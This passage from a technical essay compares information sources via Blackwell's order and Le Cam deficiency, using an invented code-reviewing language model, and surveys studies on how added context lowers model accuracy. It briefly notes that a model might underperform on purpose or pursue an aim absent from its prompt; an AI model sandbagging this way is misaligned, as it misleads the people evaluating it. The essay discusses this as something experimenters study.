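| 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The bias grows roughly with the square root of one less than the number of groups, and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. It can therefore favour one context over another. For example, if a longer text leads the reviewer to state 50 different probabilities instead of 10, the longer text will look better even if it adds no information.

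Splitting the sample corrects this. The experimenter divides the items into two halves, uses the first to choose an action for each group, and scores those actions on the second. The random reviewer then scores 0.50 on average. For an informative reviewer, the score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen rule's expected score. That can't exceed the best rule's expected score, so any remaining bias is downwards. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores uses all the data. As with resampling, the split must be by item. The experimenter can also use one half to find the threshold with the largest difference and the other to measure the difference at that threshold.

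### The size of a failure

When no garbling exists, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) recommends measuring how close one comes by *Le Cam's deficiency*, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. It is the smallest error with which one experiment can imitate another:

$$\delta(P,Q)=\min_M\max_\theta\;\frac12\sum_a\Big|\sum_s M(a\mid s)P(s\mid\theta)-Q(a\mid\theta)\Big|.$$

Here $M$ is a noise table, as in the definition of a garbling. Each $M$ has a worst error, which is the error in the state where the imitation is worst. The deficiency is the smallest worst error over all $M$. With two actions, the error in a state is the difference in the probability of "block". The deficiency is zero exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.

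C blocks 60% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. B's best imitation of C blocks 53.2% and 11.8%, so both rates are off by 6.8 percentage points and the error is 0.068. B blocks 90% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones. C's best imitation of B blocks 73.3% and 36.7%, so the error is 0.167.

An estimated deficiency is never negative, so chance alone makes it positive even when one table truly ranks above the other. To see how large it gets by chance, the experimenter can replace C's table with B's best imitation of it and draw new samples from B and the replacement. With 200 changes per state, only about 5% of such samples would have a deficiency above 0.04. When C imitates B, the 5% cutoff is about 0.05. Both actual deficiencies are above their cutoffs. The same check works for three or more states, where there is no single curve of thresholds to compare.

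The deficiency also limits how much expected payoff someone can lose by using B's verdicts instead of C's. They can run the imitation, which gives every action nearly the same probability in each state as C's verdicts would. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their expected payoff is at most 0.068 lower than with C, whatever the prior. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) gives the general theorem, and Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, shows that some decision problem produces a loss of that size.

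If the best and worst outcomes for a change differ by $1,000, replacing C with B loses at most $68 per change on average, and replacing B with C loses at most $167. This assumes that the team makes the best use of the verdicts, including overruling them. If errors are equally serious, the losses reach these limits when 18% of changes are faulty for replacing C with B, and 70% for replacing B with C. When half of changes are faulty, the largest possible losses are $42 and $118. A team can work backwards from such losses to choose a margin for equivalence.

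*Weighted Garbling* (2024) measures the worst-case ratio of two sources' values instead of the difference. With two states, it ranks one source above another if the first source's most extreme posteriors lie outside the second's. The all-or-nothing source from the first section therefore ranks above the steady one and is always worth at least two-thirds as much. There is no such minimum in the other direction, because the steady source is worth nothing at some thresholds where the all-or-nothing source is still useful. This looser order doesn't rank B and C either.

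### Narrowing the question

Two contexts that can't be ranked over all decision problems may still have a ranking over the ones that can occur. The simplest restriction is to a range of error costs. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends plotting each forecast's score against the decision threshold, and in its solar flare example, which of two forecasts is better depends on how much weight each threshold gets. In the exact tables, C overtakes B once a wrong block is twice as bad as a missed fault. With 200 changes per state, separate one-sided tests at the 5% level can establish B's advantage when a wrong block is between 1 and about 1.3 times as bad as a missed fault, and C's advantage when it is between about 3.3 and nearly 8 times as bad. Between 1.3 and 3.3, the tests can't establish either advantage.

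This restriction assumes that the team can put a range on how much worse a missed fault is than a wrong block. It also assumes that faulty changes are as common in use as in the sample. If only 10% of changes were faulty, C would be better unless a missed fault were more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrong block.

Lehmann's order, mentioned in the first section, covers only problems in which higher actions suit higher states. As Cheng and Kim explain, it allows the noise to differ between states, provided that it is more likely to raise the signal in lower states. It can't rank B and C, which involve only two states, but it could help if the experimenter distinguished minor from serious faults. Suppose the reviewer flagged changes at these rates:

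| Context | Sound | Minor fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The first context ranks higher in Lehmann's order but not in Blackwell's. Any garbling of the first table that matches the second for sound changes and serious faults flags 45% of minor faults, while the second table has 50% flagged. Someone who wanted to pick out minor faults alone, perhaps as practice for new developers, could therefore do slightly better with the second context, but Lehmann's order excludes that aim. Lehmann's order also requires higher signals to become relatively more likely as the state rises, which the experimenter should check in both tables.

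*Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* (Chen, 2025) defines an order that covers every problem with only two actions and doesn't need ordered states. It can rank more pairs than Blackwell's order when there are three or more states. A team that will only ever block or merge loses nothing from the restriction to two actions.

We can also compare sources by taking many independent signals from each. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) defines one source as dominating another in large samples if $n$ signals from it rank above $n$ signals from the other for every sufficiently large $n$. The steady and all-or-nothing sources show how this can happen. The all-or-nothing source ranks above the steady one exactly when it gives at least as many correct guesses at even odds.

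| Independent signals | Correct, steady source | Correct, all-or-nothing source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0.935 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.961 |

The all-or-nothing source ranks higher with two signals but not with three, and ranks higher again with four or more. Mu and colleagues report another pair of sources that is ranked with two signals but not with three.

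Their general test uses the *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how much the signals differ between two states:

$$R_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\log\sum_s P(s\mid\theta)^t\,P(s\mid\theta')^{1-t}.$$

One source dominates another in large samples exactly when its divergence is larger for every positive $t$ (using the formula's limit at $t=1$), whichever state comes first. The theorem assumes that there are two states, that no signal proves either state, and that the two sources differ in the strength of their strongest evidence for each state. The dominating source may have signals of unlimited strength. When $t$ is very large, the divergence depends only on the strongest evidence. C has the stronger evidence for a fault and B has the stronger evidence for soundness, so neither dominates, however many signals there are. For tables with two states and two verdicts, the large-sample order never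 ranks a pair that Blackwell's order leaves unranked.

The signals must also be independent given the state, which rules out repeated reviews of one log. This condition suits cases where many texts each give separate evidence about the state, such as using many of a contributor's changes to judge whether they are careless.

If a team learns before each review how harmful each kind of error would be, it can keep both B and C and use whichever suits that review. Wang proves that such a pair is at least as good as a third source in every decision problem if and only if some random choice between the two, with the selected source disclosed, ranks above the third source in Blackwell's order.

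## How added text makes a model's choices worse

When both kinds of error are equally bad, the invented code reviewer earns 0.85 per change from source B, the change with its test log. It earns only 0.775 from source C, which adds a long discussion among developers. A reader who can ignore text never loses by having more of it. But training leaves a language model with one way of responding to any given text, and that response may be good for the log alone and poor for the log with a discussion attached. Experiments have found several causes of such losses, and the remedies differ. (A model might also underperform on purpose, which a later section covers.)

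### Length alone

Du and colleagues put padding between the evidence and the question. To check whether models could still find the evidence, they asked each model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With prompts padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, about as often as without padding, but its accuracy on the questions still dropped by 24.2%.

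The essays used as padding might have distracted the models. The team therefore also hid the padding from the models' attention, so that they could use only the words of the short prompt, which were now further apart.

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no padding | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
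| School maths problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

These figures may overstate the effect of length, because hidden tokens did more damage than visible neutral text in Liu's comparison. Du's team also put blank space before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. At 30,000 blanks, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Distance from the question can't explain that drop, though it might have occurred because 30,000 blanks are such an unusual input. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three numbers without error at every length.

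### Misleading passages on the right topic

Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt, so the added text is usually about the right topic. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the prompt the same length and varied what filled it. Each prompt had one passage with the answer, so the texts all rank equally in Blackwell's order. The rest of the prompt mixed repeated filler sentences with misleading passages, which a keyword search had found for the question but which didn't contain the answer. The table gives accuracy on 200 questions that people had typed into Google.

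| Share of misleading passages | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 87.0% | 68.0% |
| 1% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 72.5% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 85.0% | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 62.0% | 32.5% |

In the long prompts, more than half of the total loss had occurred by the time misleading passages made up a tenth of the prompt. That tenth is about 100 passages in a 128,000-token prompt but only about three in a 4,000-token prompt, where they did no visible harm.

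Gao and her co-authors explain the pattern by how a model divides its attention. The attention weights over a prompt add up to 1, so passages compete for them. If $p$ is the share of misleading passages, the weight on the passage with the answer is roughly

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}.$$

Here $a$ is how much attention the padding would receive, relative to the answer passage, if it were all filler, $b$ is the same ratio if it were all misleading passages, and $c$ covers the rest of the prompt. In the parts of Llama that locate relevant passages, a misleading token received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. Since $b$ is much larger than $a$, the first misleading passages reduce $\alpha$ the most. But the formula predicts a much steeper fall than the one in the table. At a ratio of 340, a 1% share of misleading passages would remove about three-quarters of the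 attention on the answer, yet Llama lost only 1.5 points of accuracy at that share. Accuracy therefore isn't proportional to attention, and the formula explains the general shape of the fall at best.

The team also shortened prompts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, removing only misleading passages in one condition and only random ones in the other. Accuracy rose about equally in both conditions as the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing misleading passages improved accuracy more only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the padding. Someone who deletes half of the developer discussion and sees the reviewer improve could easily credit the removal of misleading remarks when the shorter prompt was the cause. The length-matched control described earlier would distinguish between these explanations.

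A misleading passage can also interfere with what a model learned in training. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested a model with 1.9 billion parameters on questions whose answers appeared in its public training data. On the Google questions, the model was right 22.6% of the time with no document and 19.4% with a document that lacked the answer. With a passage that contained the answer, it was right 49.2% of the time. Adding one misleading document between that passage and the question lowered this to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%. The model is tiny by current standards, so the drops may differ in size for larger models.

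### Passages that should have no effect

Some added text is irrelevant to the answer rather than misleading about it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared the choices models made with and without a short passage before a task. In the first set of tasks, a model chose between a more and a less cautious way of running something, such as checking once more or going ahead. The passage described either failures or good results.

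Without a passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the less cautious option 50% of the time. It did so 0.5% of the time after an account of failures and 67% of the time after an account of good results. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 41%, 0.7% and 83%. Both models answered without reasoning first. These shifts show that the passages affect the models' choices, but not that they make those choices worse, because the tasks have no correct answer and a report of failures can be a sensible reason for caution.

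A shopping task provides better evidence of harm. Five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The added passages reviewed features that weren't on the list, such as packaging and appearance, so the correct choice stayed the same. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism of it raised the probability by 17.1. The effect depended far more on which product the review was about than on whether the review was favourable. A developer discussion that mentions possible faults only to dismiss them might likewise make the code reviewer block more changes.

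Zheng and colleagues also tried telling the models to evaluate the passages critically. In the first set of tasks, this reduced the effect of bad news by about 37%, but partly because it made the models more cautious even without a passage, lowering the share of less cautious choices from 43% to 34%. An experimenter who adds such an instruction should therefore also repeat the runs without the passages, or a change in the baseline could look like better use of the context. Reasoning didn't help in Qwen3-32B, the one model where the researchers compared it directly. Good news moved its choices by 23.5 points more with reasoning on than with it off.

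### The same words in a different order

Rearranging the parts of a prompt doesn't change how informative it is. Anyone can restore the original order, so each version is a garbling of the other and the two rank equally. Any difference in a model's choices must come from how the model processes them.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and answer options. It fell to 54.5% when the passage came after them, almost the same as with no passage.

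Ok and Lee attribute this to the way most language models process text. At each word, the model can use only the words before it. If the options come first, the model has already processed them by the time it reaches the passage and can't revise that processing. It has to compare the passage with all the options at the very end. Three experiments support the explanation:

- Models that process text in both directions showed almost no difference between the two orders.
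- When the researchers put the passage first but stopped the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. (That is lower than with the passage last, so the intervention probably did some damage of its own.)
- Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%.

They tested two other explanations. Showing a model up to five worked examples in the unfavourable order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with that order isn't the main cause. The models hadn't forgotten the options either, since they could recite them at least as well with the passage last.

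The difference was 6 to 7 points for passages of about 70 tokens and 21 to 25 points for passages of about 200 to 300. A model that reasons before it answers can restate the options after reading the passage, which may reduce the difference, but the study doesn't test this. For the code reviewer, it is safer to put the log and the discussion before the question and the list of verdicts, and to use the same order for every context source.

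### Cutting text removes evidence as well as distraction

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that shortening a long context to test whether it hurts accuracy can give the wrong answer. If the cut removes evidence along with irrelevant text, the loss in accuracy from the missing evidence can hide any gain from removing the irrelevant text.

Arjmandi shortened the same prompts in two ways. One removed the middle, whatever it contained, and the other removed only text that wasn't needed for the answer. In BABILong, one of the benchmarks, simple facts about people and objects are scattered through the text of old books, and the model has to answer a question such as where an object is. The table shows accuracy on 240 of these questions with the full text and with prompts shortened towards a quarter of their length.

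| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Each model read the full texts twice, and the two scores differed by at most 1.2 points. Removing the middle left all the facts intact in fewer than 1% of the prompts. Haiku and Sonnet do better without most of the long text, but someone who tested them only by removing the middle would conclude that they need it.

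Removing the middle is a garbling in Blackwell's sense because it discards information about the answer, so a drop in accuracy is expected. Removing only irrelevant text does not change the text's Blackwell ranking, so Haiku's and Sonnet's gains measure how much the extra text had lowered their accuracy. The averages probably understate those gains, because a quarter of the prompts came from a version of the benchmark with no book text to remove.

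Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing, which Arjmandi attributes to their already doing too well to improve. That fits GPT-5.5, which scored 92%, but not Opus 4.7, which scored 72%. On the hardest questions in the longest texts, Opus was right about half the time with or without the irrelevant book text, so that text doesn't seem to have been what held it back. On a second benchmark, in which models trace connections in a network, removing irrelevant text made no significant difference to any of the four models.

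It can also be hard to tell which text is irrelevant. In a third benchmark, a model must reproduce one reply from a long conversation. Cutting the conversation lowered Sonnet's score by 11 points, even when every exchange that matched the request was kept. Arjmandi suggests that the other exchanges supplied useful context.

It is hard to tell from these results how large the harm is today. The big losses from length and misleading passages come mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2024. The larger models in Arjmandi's experiment, from 2026, lost little or nothing to irrelevant book text, but such text is much easier to ignore than a misleading passage on the right topic. Passages placed before a decision strongly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, but only in tasks without a correct answer and with its reasoning switched off. For a current model, the experimenter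 should measure the loss directly, using the kind of text the model will get.

### Usable information

Du's team improved accuracy on long prompts by having the model first copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new conversation that contained only the copy. On school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral did better with the copy even though it wrote the copy from the long prompt alone, which makes the copy a garbling of that prompt and means it can't contain more information about the answer.

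*Usable information* is a measure that allows for this. Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied it to language models. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the thing to predict, and $\mathcal V$ the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\min_{p\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}[-\log p(Y)]-\min_{p\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}[-\log p(Y\mid X)].$$

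The first term is the average prediction error of the best predictor in $\mathcal V$ without the text, and the second is the average error of the best one with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information.

O'Connor and Andreas illustrate the difference with a hashed password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. The hash narrows the password down to a few candidates, so it is very informative to a reader with unlimited computing power. No known efficient program can recover the password, so the hash has almost no usable information for any practical reader. If someone with enormous computing power works out the candidates and lists them, the list is a garbling of the hash and ranks no higher in Blackwell's order, but it has far more usable information.

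A summary of a test log can help the reviewer for the same reason. The summary's writer does some of the reading, which the reviewer might do badly. The gain isn't guaranteed, because the summary may leave out something important. Du's team likewise noted that copying out evidence helps only when the model can find it first.

By definition, usable information is never negative, because the set of predictors must include ones that ignore the text. The definition also assumes that the reader uses the best predictor in the set for each kind of text. O'Connor and Andreas approximated this by training a new model with GPT-2's design for every version of the text they studied. Deleting every word except nouns from the nearer part of the context removed only 20% of the usable information. Deleting everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the more distant part slightly improved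 predictions. They suspect this was because the shorter text left the model fewer chance patterns to learn from its training data. Such deletions did much more damage when they were made only at test time, for a model trained on ordinary text.

The code reviewer is in that second situation, because nobody retrains it for each context source. The relevant set of predictors therefore contains only predictors that turn the reviewer's verdict into a probability without seeing anything else. If half the changes are faulty, the usable information about faults for this set is 0.28 under source B and 0.19 under source C (in natural-log units), although C's text contains everything in B's. Blackwell's theorem doesn't limit how a fixed reader's performance changes from one text to the next, so a text that contains more information can still lead to worse choices.

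### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Nearly all of these studies report accuracy, which is the expected payoff in one decision problem, where all right answers have the same payoff and so do all wrong answers. A drop in accuracy shows that the added text made the model worse for that problem, but not whether it made the model worse for every problem.

Suppose neutral padding makes the code reviewer guess at random on 3 in every 14 changes, and on the rest it chooses as it does under source B. Its accuracy then falls to 77.5%, the same as under source C.

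| Context | Faulty: block | Sound: block | Accuracy | Loss if a wrong block is 3 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 85% | 0.35 |
| B with padding | 0.81 | 0.26 | 77.5% | 0.49 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 77.5% | 0.275 |

The last column gives the expected loss per change for someone who makes the best use of the verdicts, counting a missed fault as 1. Random guesses don't depend on the state, so the table with padding is a garbling of B's, and no team would do better with it. C's table isn't a garbling of B's, and a team that minds wrong blocks three times as much as missed faults should prefer C. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a study has to report how often the model takes each action in each state.

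One experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to this. Five open models judged nine false claims about wind energy and a true counterpart of each, with and without first reading passages about unrelated everyday activities. The passages raised acceptance of the false claims by 14.2 points more than acceptance of the true ones, which hardly changed on average. If acceptance of the true claims had not changed at all, the table with the passages would be a garbling of the one without them, and the passages would have made the models' verdicts worse, or no better, for every decision problem. However, the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims without the passages, which left little room for an increase, and nine pairs of claims are too few to establish a ranking.

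## What it means when no ordering fits the choices

The invented code reviewer earns less per change from source C (0.775) than from source B (0.85), although C contains everything in B. A reviewer that updates by Bayes' rule, picks the best action for the stated payoffs and reads without effort could not do worse with C. At least one of those assumptions must therefore be false for this reviewer, and the remedy depends on which one.

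### Two kinds of violation

Let source $P$ contain source $Q$ by construction, as C contains B. Let $U_d(P)$ be the average payoff of the model's own choices in decision problem $d$ when it reads texts from $P$, scored with the payoffs stated in the prompt. A violation has occurred if, for at least one problem,

$$U_d(P)<U_d(Q)$$

by more than chance would explain. With 200 changes per state, one review of each and separate samples for the two sources, the reviewer's drop of 0.075 is almost three standard errors. An experimenter who tries many problems needs the joint intervals described earlier.

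The other kind of violation needs only one context. It occurs when no single experiment, used optimally in every problem, could have produced all the model's choices. The simplest case is failing NIAS in one problem, but a violation can also occur when each table passes NIAS on its own. Suppose that under source B the reviewer blocks 90% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones when the two errors are equally bad. When the prompt makes a wrong block twice as bad, it blocks 70% of faulty changes and still 20% of sound ones. Both tables pass NIAS, but in the second problem the reviewer loses 0.35 per change, and it would have lost only 0.25 by choosing as it did in the first. If it got the same information from the log both times, it didn't make full use of that information in the second problem.

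Doval and colleagues show that overall choice frequencies can also be enough to check whether one experiment fits the choices in several problems, but this check will miss violations that full choice tables reveal.

### Incomparable tables violate nothing

Two unrelated sources, such as a cough and a fever, are often incomparable without anyone having made a mistake. Less obviously, a perfect reader can produce incomparable choice tables even when one text contains the other.

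Suppose that half of 1,000 changes are faulty. Under source B, the reviewer merges 450 changes, of which 50 are faulty and 400 are sound. A longer text flags 90 of these 450, including all 50 faulty ones, and shows that the other 360 are sound. With equal penalties for wrong blocks and wrong merges, an ideal reviewer now also blocks the 90, since more than half are faulty, and its payoff rises from 0.85 to 0.86. But a "block" is now weaker evidence of a fault (78% of blocked changes are faulty, compared with 82% before), while a "merge" now guarantees that the change is sound. Neither table is therefore a garbling of the other. If the penalty for wrong blocks were high enough, the same reviewer would merge the 90 doubtful changes again, so its verdicts at one penalty ratio don't show everything it knows.

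The tables for B and C are incomparable too. What makes that pair a violation is the lower payoff from the longer text.

### Beliefs that follow the wrong rule

Blackwell showed that more information never hurts a Bayesian. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks whether a reader who is never hurt by more information must be Bayesian. He focuses on rules that *systematically distort beliefs*, in which the reader's belief is a fixed function $\varphi$ of the correct posterior $\mu$, regardless of the signal's source. For example, a reviewer that always doubles the correct odds against an event follows such a rule.

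For a reader like this, "the value of information" has two meanings. The reader chooses the action $a^*$ that looks best at its distorted belief, and one can average the payoff of that action using either the correct posterior or the reader's own belief:

$$W(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[u(a^*(\varphi(\mu)),\theta)\big],\qquad V(\varphi(\mu))=\max_a\mathbb{E}_{\varphi(\mu)}\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

Whitmeyer calls the first valuation *paternalistic* and the second *non-paternalistic*. An experimenter who scores verdicts against the true states is measuring the first.

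An updating rule is *Blackwell monotone* if a better experiment never lowers the value in any decision problem. It is strictly Blackwell monotone if every strictly better experiment also raises the value in at least one problem. Whitmeyer proves that among systematic distortions, only Bayes' rule is strictly Blackwell monotone in the paternalistic sense. In the non-paternalistic sense, the strictly monotone rules are the *affine* ones that never map two different posteriors to the same belief. An affine rule rescales the correct posterior and shifts it by a fixed amount.

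The paternalistic result requires $W$ to be convex in every decision problem, since otherwise spreading beliefs around their average would sometimes hurt. A convex function can't jump in the interior of its domain, so $\varphi$ can't jump there either. Whitmeyer shows that if a continuous distortion gets some belief wrong but never makes information harmful, it must map a whole region of posteriors to one belief. An improvement in information that only moves posteriors within that region has no effect, so the rule isn't strictly monotone.

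His examples show how the harm arises. Two states are equally likely, and acting earns 20 in one and −30 in the other, while not acting earns 0. Acting is right when the probability of the good state is above 0.6. Suppose a signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 0.5625. A Bayesian never acts, so earns 0. A reader who overreacts and treats 0.5625 as 0.625 acts on the favourable signal and loses 1.67 on average across both signals. Without the signal, that reader would not have acted and would have earned 0.

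Underreaction causes problems in a different way. Suppose the reader's belief is always halfway between the prior and the correct posterior, and the second of two signals is more informative than the first.

| Signal | Correct posteriors, equally likely | Reader's beliefs | Actual payoff | Payoff by the reader's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser | 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.625 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
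| Finer | 0, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.25, 0.5625, 0.6875 | 4.58 | 1.46 |

A Bayesian earns 5 from either signal. The underreacting reader earns less from the finer signal because it fails to act on the middle result. But its beliefs move half as far from the prior as a Bayesian's, which is an affine distortion, so the finer signal still raises its payoff as calculated from those beliefs. A model's assessment that a longer text helped it is therefore poor evidence that the text did help.

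Whitmeyer also cites earlier proofs that a reader who underreacts in this way never does worse with a signal than with none, whereas an overreacting reader can lose without limit in some decision problem. So if a model's payoff is lower with a text than it could be without one, simple underreaction can't be the reason.

The theorem has an exception when there are only two states, as in the code reviewer's case. Suppose a reader's beliefs are correct except that they never go below 5% or above 95%. More information never hurts this reader, though some of it is wasted. Whitmeyer also constructs a rule of this sort whose limits widen as the source becomes more informative. That rule is strictly monotone but isn't Bayes' rule. The theorem doesn't cover it because the distortion depends on the source. Nor does the theorem cover a language model that grows more confident with longer texts, whatever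 they contain.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees harm only for some pair of sources and some payoffs, which may not be the ones an experimenter tested. Evidence for this explanation therefore has to come from the model's beliefs. If a fixed distortion maps different posteriors to different beliefs, recalibration undoes it, and the recalibrated probabilities under C should be at least as useful as those under B at every threshold. If they aren't, the model failed to extract information from C that it had extracted from B, as models did in many of the distraction studies in the previous section.

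### Checking less because a hint is available

Accuracy can also fall when the agent updates perfectly. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can check fully, which reveals the answer but deducts 0.3 points. It then gets a free hint that is right 80% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Payoff after the cost of checking |
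|---|---|---|
| No hint, guess | 50% | 0.5 |
| No hint, check | 100% | 0.7 |
| Hint, follow it | 80% | 0.8 |
| Hint, check anyway | 100% | 0.7 |

Without the hint, the agent checks and is always right, but with the hint it stops checking and its accuracy drops to 80%. The agent is still rational, and it is better off by 0.1. An experimenter who counts correct answers and ignores the cost of checking will record a violation, even though the choices fit the model of costly information that NIAC tests.

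The agent follows a hint that is right with probability $q$ instead of checking when $1-q$ is below 0.3. A hint that is right 75% of the time therefore lowers accuracy to 75%, while one that is right 65% of the time does no harm because the agent still checks. Hints lower accuracy most when they are only just reliable enough for the agent to follow. If the reward for a correct answer rises above 1.5, the agent checks again even with the hint that is right 80% of the time. A fixed distortion of beliefs would not produce this recovery, because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the action threshold.

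Free information doesn't always displace checking. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) paid students to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Of the jar's 100 balls, 60 matched its colour. Everyone saw four balls free and could buy up to five more. The researchers varied how many of the free balls came after the purchase. When the evidence was balanced, people who expected more free balls bought less. When the odds favoured one colour by 9 to 4, 54% bought at least one ball if two free ones were still to come, compared with 35% if none were. A single ball can't overturn a clear lead, so it is worth buying only if later balls might narrow that lead. The extra purchases did not make the guesses more accurate.

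It isn't obvious that a language model saves effort in this sense. It loses nothing by reading more, although its training or a limit on its output could make it behave as if it did. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in simulated collaborations with stated costs. In 32 scenarios, the best plan was to skip an optional test of a partner's work, but six of the models often ran one anyway, including Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all models, 61 could not have improved any later decision, even if they had been free.

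Those models gathered too much information, which is evidence against the simple explanation that models save effort. But ordering a test takes one line of output, while working through a long log takes a lot of reasoning, so a model might order tests freely and still avoid long logs. Counting reasoning steps or opened files, with and without the hint, would be better evidence.

### A text that changes the aim or the starting point

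The developer discussion in source C might include the remark "we can't have another false alarm". A reviewer that acted on this remark would block less, even if the prompt scored both errors equally. Its payoff would then drop because it weighed the errors differently from the prompt, and the team might even prefer the reviewer's weighting. A model could also have an aim that appears in neither the prompt nor the text, and the next section covers that case.

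The discussion could also change what the reviewer assumes about how common faults are. Verdicts alone can't distinguish this from a change in payoffs. Let $k$ be the loss from a wrong block divided by the loss from a missed fault. Blocking is right when

$$\frac{\mu(\text{faulty})}{\mu(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(t\mid\text{faulty})}{P(t\mid\text{sound})}>k,$$

where $t$ is the text and $\mu$ the prior. A reviewer that assumes even odds and treats a wrong block as four times as bad needs evidence stronger than 4 to 1. So does one that weighs the errors equally but assumes that only a fifth of changes are faulty. They make the same choices on every change. Their stated probabilities differ, however. Where the first reviewer puts a fault at 80%, the second puts it at 50%.

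*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) pairs a model's stated probabilities with payoffs estimated from its choices, and divides the model's losses between factual errors and preferences that differ from the intended ones. According to a summary by Sun, Wang and colleagues, the models tended to revert to their own preferences when users specified others. The method describes only observable behaviour, so it can't show what inside the model produced the preference.

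A model may also supply a missing payoff without saying so. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) replaced one or both error costs in some decision prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Six small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, had to say which costs, if any, were missing. When they answered directly, they were correct on only 11% to 43% of items. Fine-tuning raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. A reviewer that doesn't notice a missing cost has to assume one, and a long discussion contains many it could use.

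### Sound beliefs and the wrong action

A model can also reach the right probability and then choose badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure this by splitting *regret*, the expected loss from an action beyond the loss from the best one. Let $p^*$ be the correct probability, $\hat p$ the stated one, and $L(a,p)$ the expected loss from action $a$ at probability $p$. Three actions matter: the best one, $a^*$; the one that would be best if the stated probability were correct, $a^{\hat p}$; and the one the model took, $\hat a$. Then

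$$\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{total regret}}=\underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{optimisation residual}}.$$

Suppose a change is faulty with probability 0.7 and each kind of error has a loss of 1. Blocking the change has an average loss of 0.3, and merging it has an average loss of 0.7.

| Stated probability | Verdict | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
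|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Merge | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Merge | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Block | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

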